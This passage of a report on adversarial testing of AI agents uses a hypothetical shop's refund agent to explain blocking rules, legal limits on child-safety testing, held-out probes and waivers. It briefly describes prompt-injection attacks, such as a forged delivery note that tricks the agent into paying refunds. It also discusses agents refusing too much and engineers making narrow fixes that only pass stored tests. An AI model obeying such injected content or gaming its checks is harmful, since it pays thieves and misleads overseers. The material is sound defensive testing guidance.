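The interviewed teams prioritized correctness over security. For protection, they relied on restrictions such as giving an agent read-only access to data. Among the surveyed systems, 52% mainly served the company's own employees, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such limits may be a reasonable substitute for some adversarial testing, but the shop's agent serves the public and pays refunds without human approval.

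Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Most teams therefore lacked a fixed set of ordinary cases to replay when someone edited a prompt, let alone a set of attacks. They needed one because newer models could break agents tuned to an older one. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

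The researchers first recruited interviewees from their own professional contacts, and every system discussed had already reached real users. Teams whose agents never reached users may have tested less, or they may have tested more and found good reasons to stop development.

### Adversarial tests in public code

Reading a project's code avoids relying on what its developers remember or are willing to admit. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects that each had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. Stars are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity.

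| Kind of test found | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or tests resembling red teaming | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1% |

About half of the projects had some form of evaluation, and about one in twenty had tests that the reviewers classed as adversarial. Adversarial tests were even less common where they would be most useful. In 45 projects, the reviewers saw a way for untrusted text, such as a web page or a file, to influence what the agent did next. Of these projects, 39 had an approval or authorisation control, but 97.8% of the 45 lacked an adversarial test, which corresponds to 44 projects.

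The classification is rough, however. The project browser-use tests that text inserted into a web address can't get past its list of allowed sites. Dai and colleagues count this as a security test and list browser-use among the projects without adversarial tests. They list oh-my-claudecode among the projects with adversarial tests, and it tests that its code rejects file paths containing line breaks or other suspicious characters. Both tests check ordinary code against hostile input, and neither needs a response from a language model. The reviewers also didn't measure how often they agreed while developing the categories.

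Studies of public code probably undercount adversarial testing, because teams have good reason to keep working attacks private, as the shop would with the forged delivery note. On the other hand, a project with one adversarial test counts the same as one with 1,500, and a test file may sit in a repository for years without anyone running it.

The reviewers looked at continuous-integration files, but Dai and colleagues don't report how many projects ran evaluations or attacks from them. Even that count would be incomplete. A build file can show that tests run on each pull request or every night, but the setting that makes a check compulsory is separate, and a campaign by human testers may leave no trace in the code. To measure pull-request gates, nightly batteries and pre-release campaigns, researchers would have to question the teams as well as read the files.

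### Which parts of an agent developers test

Most of the conventional tests cover parts that behave predictably. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 39 frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications. Tools and workflows accounted for over 70% of the testing effort. The part of the agent where the model plans its actions received less than 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Tests using DeepEval, a library for evaluating model outputs, were about as rare.

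The study by Hasan and colleagues gives good reason to think that prompts receive little attention, which matters because a one-line change to the prompt was enough to make the refund agent pay a stranger. But it doesn't show how many teams ignore prompts, because the 1% is a share of tests rather than of projects. An application with 500 tests of its tools and five of its prompt would have about the same share, and five good tests might be enough for a simple prompt. Hasan and colleagues also studied unit tests, which check small pieces of code, so a team that keeps its probes in a promptfoo file would probably appear to have no prompt tests.

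Tests can also miss much of the code surrounding the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traced which code in ten popular agents depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and decides whether to allow it. On average, existing tests ran 44% of the lines in this code, compared with 49% in the projects as a whole. They ran 41% of its branches, the alternative paths that a program can take at each decision, compared with 37% overall. This code was therefore about as poorly tested as the rest.

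A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it, so Xiong and colleagues made many small, deliberate changes to the code and checked whether any test that had passed now failed. On average, the tests caught 34% of these planted faults, from 4% for the research agent RD-Agent to 71% for the coding agent Kimi Code. Tests for the typical agent probably catch fewer, because the study included only projects with at least 10,000 stars and a test suite that the researchers could run.

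Checks on tool calls were generally among the better-tested parts, while code that coordinates several agents was among the less-tested. This is encouraging for a rule like the shop's identity check, because an ordinary test can call the refund tool without an identity check and confirm that it doesn't issue the refund.

Xiong and colleagues also built a program that writes such tests, and it found 122 faults in the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 before the paper was submitted. The program also detected 43 of 250 past faults from the projects (17%), while the best existing test generator detected two.

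## How blocking rules for zero-tolerance categories are chosen

A fault found in testing blocks a release only if the team decided beforehand that it was serious enough. A shop, for example, may accept some failures in its nightly battery but block a release over a single unverified refund. "Zero tolerance" means that the team blocks the release whenever it finds such a failure, though no number of clean trials could prove that the failure never happens.

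### When one failure is enough

A single failure matters more in adversarial testing than in ordinary testing because attackers choose what to send and can keep sending it. If an ordinary question gets a wrong answer once in 30 tries, most customers who ask it still get the right one. But if an attack on a refund tool works once in 30 tries, a thief who tries it 30 times has a 64% chance of getting the money, and can then tell others how.

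But people can also copy an attack that makes the agent swear, and few teams would delay a release because the agent swore once. The table compares four kinds of failure by the reasons that might justify a one-failure rule.

| Failure | Illegal | Severe | Hard to reverse | Complete in one output | Reliable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual material involving a child | Yes for images; sometimes for text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
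| Another customer's data | Usually | Depends on the data | Yes | Yes | Yes for exact copies |
| Unverified refund | Not for the shop | Moderately, but easy to repeat | In part | Yes | Yes, the payment record |
| Insulting language | Seldom | Seldom | No | Yes | No |

The team has no discretion over outputs that the law forbids outright. For example, nobody at the shop may accept a sexual image of a child in exchange for faster answers. But a rule based on illegality alone would block too much. An agent that misstates the returns period may put the shop in breach of consumer law, but the shop would correct the wording without stopping a release over one instance. Such a rule would also miss cases where the agent gives away the shop's own money, which no law forbids.

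The severity of a leak depends on what leaks and to whom. A leaked shoe size does little harm, but a leaked address could help a violent former partner find someone. A probe can't show who will ask in live use, so the shop treats every leak of another customer's personal data as severe. Synthetic images of child abuse can also harm real children. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders often use the likenesses of children they know or of existing victims, and they use AI images to groom and blackmail children.

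A leak is worse than a refund in that its harm can't be undone. The shop's bank can sometimes recover a refund, and the shop can absorb the loss if the bank fails. Nobody can delete an image from every computer that has a copy, or make a stranger forget an address.

All four failures do their harm in one output, so a reviewer can judge each case separately. A one-failure rule can't work for unfair treatment, because no single trial is a failure. If the agent grants vouchers more readily to customers with certain names, each conversation may look reasonable, and only a comparison of hundreds would reveal the pattern.

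How reliable the check has to be depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged failure is real, *H* the expected loss from releasing a version that has it, and *D* the cost of a delay. Stopping costs *D*, and going ahead costs *qH* on average, so stopping is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{D}{H}.$$

Suppose thieves would obtain 200 refunds of $80 before the shop noticed, a loss of $16,000, and holding a release for half a day costs $400. The shop should hold the release if the flag has more than a 2.5% chance of being correct. Even if only 22% of a judge's flags were correct, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a flag would justify a pause while someone reads the conversation. If an insult costs $100 in goodwill, a single insult doesn't justify the $400 delay, even when the team is certain it occurred.

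Delaying a pull request may cost only $40, because the author still has the change open, so the gate can be stricter about minor faults than the release process. The amounts are invented, and a real team would also be guessing. The formula doesn't apply where the law forbids the output, because an expensive delay doesn't make the output legal.

### Four forms of rule

The simplest rule blocks whenever a regression case fails. It suits the pull-request gate, where every stored case passes on the main version and any new failure probably comes from the change under review. It can apply even to minor faults, because the author can usually fix the change within minutes. The rule protects only against failures the team already knows about, so it is not enough for a zero-tolerance category.

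When the harm is an action, the team can set a hard limit and have ordinary code check it. For example, a refund tool can reject any payment without a successful identity check, and the test job fails if a payment goes through anyway. This rule works in pull-request gates, nightly batteries and pre-release campaigns, and the same code protects customers after the release. It is the best form of zero-tolerance rule because it covers attacks nobody has written yet.

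Code can also detect some leaks of customer details in replies. The shop gives each invented customer in its test database a unique address and telephone number, then searches every reply for details that belong to anyone except the customer in the conversation. This search finds every exact copy but misses hints such as "the last person who ordered this lives on your street", so a language-model judge looks for those, and a person reads what it flags.

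A ceiling on the attack success rate suits harms the shop can tolerate occasionally. The shop passes a run only if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 3%, the run passes on an ordinary night of 18 failures in 1,500, because the interval ends at 1.9%. The night with 36 failures doesn't pass because its interval ends at 3.3%, although its observed rate was 2.4%.

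This rule requires a fairly large test, because a category with fewer than 125 probes can't meet a 3% ceiling even if none of them fails. With 300 independent probes for insulting language, the shop can accept up to three failures. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of polite replies would produce four or more false flags on about one night in fifteen, so someone reads the flagged replies before the job fails. The rule belongs in the nightly battery because a pre-release campaign's success rate doesn't estimate any average.

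The remaining form of rule forbids any result worse than the baseline. It suits the nightly battery when nobody can say what the right level is, as with the share of difficult requests that the agent should pass to a person. It is unsafe on its own for a zero-tolerance category, because if the baseline already leaks two addresses a night, a new version that leaks the same two will pass.

### Where the categories come from

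The clearest categories come from the law and can change quickly. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act contained no ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. The Council, which represents the member states, first added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EU lawmakers adopted the amendments on 8 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, and the ban has applied since 2 December. A team that wrote its list of zero-tolerance categories at the start of 2026 would have had to revise it within the year.

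*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two parts of the ban. One covers realistic material that shows, without explicit consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. The other covers child sexual abuse material as an EU directive defines it. The penalty can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and that individuals can complain to them or go to court.

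The refund agent writes only text, so the ban on intimate images hardly affects it. The ban would matter more if the shop added a tool that edits customers' uploaded photographs to show them wearing a coat, because someone could upload a photograph of a stranger and ask the tool to remove her clothes. The tool could still change the coat's colour, since an alteration is not "manipulation" under the ban if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown.

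Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the law applies to a provider only if such material is the system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. The European Parliament's *AI Act* summary adds that providers can't put such systems on the market without adequate technical safeguards. An image that nobody can reproduce may therefore not put a provider in breach. But once a tester has found a method that works in 21 of 30 trials, the shop could hardly claim that the outcome was unforeseeable.

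The shop would therefore stop the release at the first confirmed image, without waiting for a lawyer to decide whether the result is reproducible enough, and then measure how often the attack works. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the official interpretation may still change.

Voluntary lists are broader and less decisive. NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 names 12 risks, including abusive content, breaches of privacy and weak information security. It also names environmental impact, which can't be judged from a single conversation. The list can help a team spot harms it has forgotten, but it doesn't determine which harms should stop a release.

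Hazard taxonomies sort harmful answers into types so that different tests can use the same labels. The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 types, including child sexual exploitation, privacy, hate and defamation. It grades a system by the share of its answers that break the rules, which is a sensible way to compare products. A team that adopted the labels would still have to exclude child sexual exploitation from that share and set a stricter rule for it.

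None of these lists includes refunds to unverified customers. The shop found that category by asking how its own agent could harm the business and its customers. For an agent with tools, the list of its permissions is probably the most useful source of zero-tolerance categories, because each permission suggests an action the agent should never take unless some condition is met.

### Why a capability threshold is a different kind of rule

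The largest developers publish safety frameworks whose thresholds differ from blocking rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

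The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked similarly. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed its stronger protections against misuse for weapons, so it put them in place and released the model.

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do if misused. If a model crosses it, the developer needs better safeguards and can release the model once they are good enough. A blocking rule concerns what the finished system, including its safeguards, did when attacked. If the shop let its agent pay refunds of any size, it would need a stronger identity check. If a test then got past that check, the release would be blocked.

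The two meet when a developer has to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends documenting the evidence, which can include attacks by human testers on the safeguards together or separately, replays of existing datasets, and automated searches for weaknesses. It also advises developers to have outsiders gather or assess some of this evidence, and to reassess the safeguards regularly even after they have passed. A successful attack at this stage can block a release much as the forged delivery note did, but the frameworks leave more to judgment because they set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

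Copying a laboratory's categories would also give the shop the wrong priorities. A refund agent is unlikely to help anyone make a chemical weapon much more than the underlying model already could, and the model's developer is better placed to test for that risk. The shop can keep a few refusal probes for such requests and focus most of its testing on payments and personal data.

### Testing for material that is illegal to create

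Most tests in a zero-tolerance category try to provoke the forbidden output and check whether it appears. For sexual images of children, a successful test could itself be a crime, because UK law forbids making, possessing or distributing such images, including those made with AI. Developers therefore can't test directly whether a model will produce them, and most have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. A government minister told the House of Lords that testers "face significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

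The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides for authorised testing but does not yet permit anyone to test. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create defences by regulation for people the government has authorised. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and make it an offence to break a condition. They need Parliament's approval, according to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). A developer can rely on the defence only once regulations are in force and it holds its own authorisation.

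A shop probably won't be authorised, because AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations. The press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples.

A team that handles only text also needs legal advice, because UK law forbids possessing guidance on how to sexually abuse children, and a model could write such guidance. The minister Hanson explained in a letter about the bill that the government had widened the testing power beyond images to include, for instance, advice on grooming techniques.

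The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not in force in August 2026. The factsheet says that it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. A tester who wants to remove a model's protections to see what it would produce should still ask a lawyer first.

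Testers in the United States face similar uncertainty. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a practitioner named Rust-Smith says his team would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. One proposal would give testers a narrow immunity. Critics fear that offenders would pose as testers, and the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the immunity to a company's own employees and contractors.

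Until a team has permission, it has to rely on substitutes. The shop could test the request filter of its photograph tool by replacing the image generator with a stand-in that records any request that gets through. A single such request counts as a failure. This test can't create an illegal image, but it checks only the filter and doesn't show what the generator would do with a request that the filter missed.

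The shop can also test for lawful abilities that would make the illegal one more likely. *Safety by Design One Year of Progress*, by the child-protection organisation Thorn, warns that a model may combine harmless images of children with adult sexual content, even if its training data contained no abuse images. A clothing shop has no need for nudity, so it can prohibit the tool from producing any. Adult testers can check this with photographs of themselves. If the tool undresses a consenting adult, the shop has found a serious fault without making an image of a child. A pass is less conclusive, because the tool may respond differently to other photographs.

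The same method works for non-consensual intimate images of adults, where the offence depends on the lack of consent. Creating such an image has been illegal in the UK since February 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images*. If a tester agrees in writing to the use of her own photograph, the test should be lawful and can still reveal a tool's failure to check for consent.

For text, the shop can limit the agent's reply to about a sentence, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal before the agent writes anything substantial. It can also ask the model's provider for test results. Developers who follow the industry principles in Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commit to releasing models only after evaluating them for child safety. Thorn also recommends outside assessments, partly because the law limits what companies can do themselves.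 *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025) lists other obstacles, including the lack of standard evaluation datasets and of methods that work at scale.

Automatic detection is of limited help with newly generated images. Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that *hash matching* compares a digital fingerprint of each image with a database of known illegal images, and can block a match without anyone having to look at it. The method is good at finding copies, but an image that a model has just generated will normally have no match in the database.

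So this category can't follow the shop's usual procedure, in which a person confirms the failure and stores the evidence. Passing a suspect image around the office or attaching it to a bug report could be a further offence. Instead, the shop blocks on the first flag, stops the job and follows a procedure its lawyers have already approved for securing and reporting the material. It can accept more false blocks here than in any other category because a support agent should almost never trigger the flag.

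### False blocks, narrow fixes and excessive refusal

Developers who have seen several false blocks may start to assume that the next one is false too, and a 60-probe gate with an imperfect judge could easily stop a quarter of harmless changes. When the gate blocks a change, the team reruns the flagged probe ten times to learn how often the failure occurs, and a reviewer reads the original trial within an hour. The reruns help the engineer find the cause, but they can't clear the change.

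The shop keeps a record of false blocks for each probe. If a probe's verdicts are wrong more often than right in a month, it gives only a warning until an engineer repairs its judge. Suspending a block is undesirable in a zero-tolerance category, but a rule that everyone overrides also offers little protection. Probes judged from payment records should rarely need this repair.

A strict rule on regression cases also encourages engineers to fix only those cases. For example, someone could add a line to the prompt saying that delivery notes never prove identity. The stored attack would then fail, but the same forgery in a gift message might still work. The shop therefore keeps a permanent set of 100 *held-out* probes that engineers can't read, which extends the method of its post-campaign retest to every release. After each release candidate passes the known cases, the job runs the held-out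 ones and reports only how many failed.

If none of 100 known cases fails but five of 100 comparable held-out ones do, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so the team has good reason to suspect a narrow fix. An engineer eventually has to read the failed probes to repair the fault. Those probes then become ordinary regression cases, so testers have to keep writing replacements. Held-out probes are better suited to the release candidate than to the pull-request gate, where developers would see the result many times a day and could gradually fit the agent to it.

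The most serious objection to zero-tolerance rules is that an agent can satisfy all of them by refusing to do anything useful. An engineer under pressure to release may push the agent toward this unintentionally, since each warning added to the prompt can make it a little more likely to refuse.

The few ordinary requests already in the gate may not reveal this, so the shop also pairs attacks with *matched harmless requests*, which resemble the attack but deserve help. For example, a verified customer asks for a refund in the same words as the thief, another asks for the address on her own order, and a third pastes in an abusive message from a courier to complain about it. For the child-safety probes, a parent asks about sizes in children's swimwear, and a worried customer asks how to report abuse. If the agent answers none of these requests, it refuses too much to be useful to honest customers.

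One refusal among these requests is usually an inconvenience, so the shop compares the new version's results with the baseline's. Suppose the old version helped with 97 of 100 requests and the new one helps with 85, refusing 13 that the old one answered and answering one that it refused. If the change had made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 1,100 chance that at least 13 of the 14 changed results would be refusals. The shop would hold that release, even if every attack failed. The engineer should look for a repair that doesn't depend on the agent's caution, such as the check inside the refund tool.

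### Waivers

Sometimes a team has good reason to release a version that has failed testing. Suppose the live agent is revealing customers' addresses and a repair is ready, but the gate blocks it because a refund probe fails. That probe also fails on the live version, so blocking the repair would leave both faults in place. The shop could instead release the repair with the refund tool switched off and have its staff handle refund requests for two days.

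A waiver makes such a decision explicit. At the shop, the author of a change can't sign a waiver for her own work. The product owner can sign for minor failures. If the failure involves a refund or a data leak, both the security lead, who knows how the attack works, and the manager accountable for lost money or harm to customers have to sign. Neither can waive a failure that involves illegal material, because their approval wouldn't make it lawful.

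Each waiver covers one failure in one version. It records the probe, the full trial, how often the failure recurred, the reason for going ahead, the temporary protection, the person who will repair the fault and the expiry date. Waivers for serious failures last at most seven days, and other waivers last at most 14. The job automatically starts blocking again when the waiver expires. Someone more senior must sign any renewal.

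If the judge was wrong, the reviewer corrects the verdict and no waiver is needed. The shop records corrections and waivers separately and reviews both every quarter. Many corrections point to a bad judge, while many waivers suggest either that the rule is too strict or that managers have stopped taking it seriously. The reasons given for the waivers should show which.

Some managers may hesitate to sign a document showing that the company knew about a fault. That hesitation is useful if it makes them examine the risk more closely. Even if the decision weren't recorded, the test results and the engineers' messages would still show that the company knew.

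### The shop's decision table

The table applies these rules to the refund agent. At the gate, any confirmed failure of a stored case blocks the merge, even in a minor category. The release rules are more selective because a delay is more disruptive at that stage. The row for intimate images applies only if the shop adds the photograph tool.

| Result | Pull-request gate | Nightly battery | Pre-release campaign | Waiver |
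|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified refund paid | One confirmed case blocks | One confirmed case holds the next release | One confirmed case stops the release | Security lead and payments manager, 7 days, refund tool off |
| Agent tries to pay, but the tool refuses | Warning | Holds if significantly more frequent than in the baseline | Testers look for a way past the tool | Product owner, 14 days |
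| Another customer's data revealed | One confirmed case blocks | One confirmed case holds the next release | One confirmed case stops the release | Security lead and customer-data manager, 7 days, order lookup off |
| Sexual material involving a child | One flag blocks, before any confirmation | One flag stops the job and holds the next release | One flag stops the release and starts the legal procedure | None |
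| Intimate image of a person without a consent check | One confirmed case blocks | One confirmed case holds the next release | One confirmed case stops the release | None |
| Insulting language | A failed regression case blocks | Holds above 3 confirmed failures in 300 probes | Repair, but no automatic stop | Product owner, 14 days |
| All attacks together | No rate rule | Holds if the rate rises by over one point or the interval reaches 3% | No rate rule | Product owner, 14 days |
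| Harmless requests refused | A failed stored request blocks | Holds if significantly worse than the baseline | Retest after every repair | Product owner, 14 days |
| Probes missing or still in error after a retry | Blocks | Run is incomplete and holds the next release | Finish the planned tests first | None; rerun the job |
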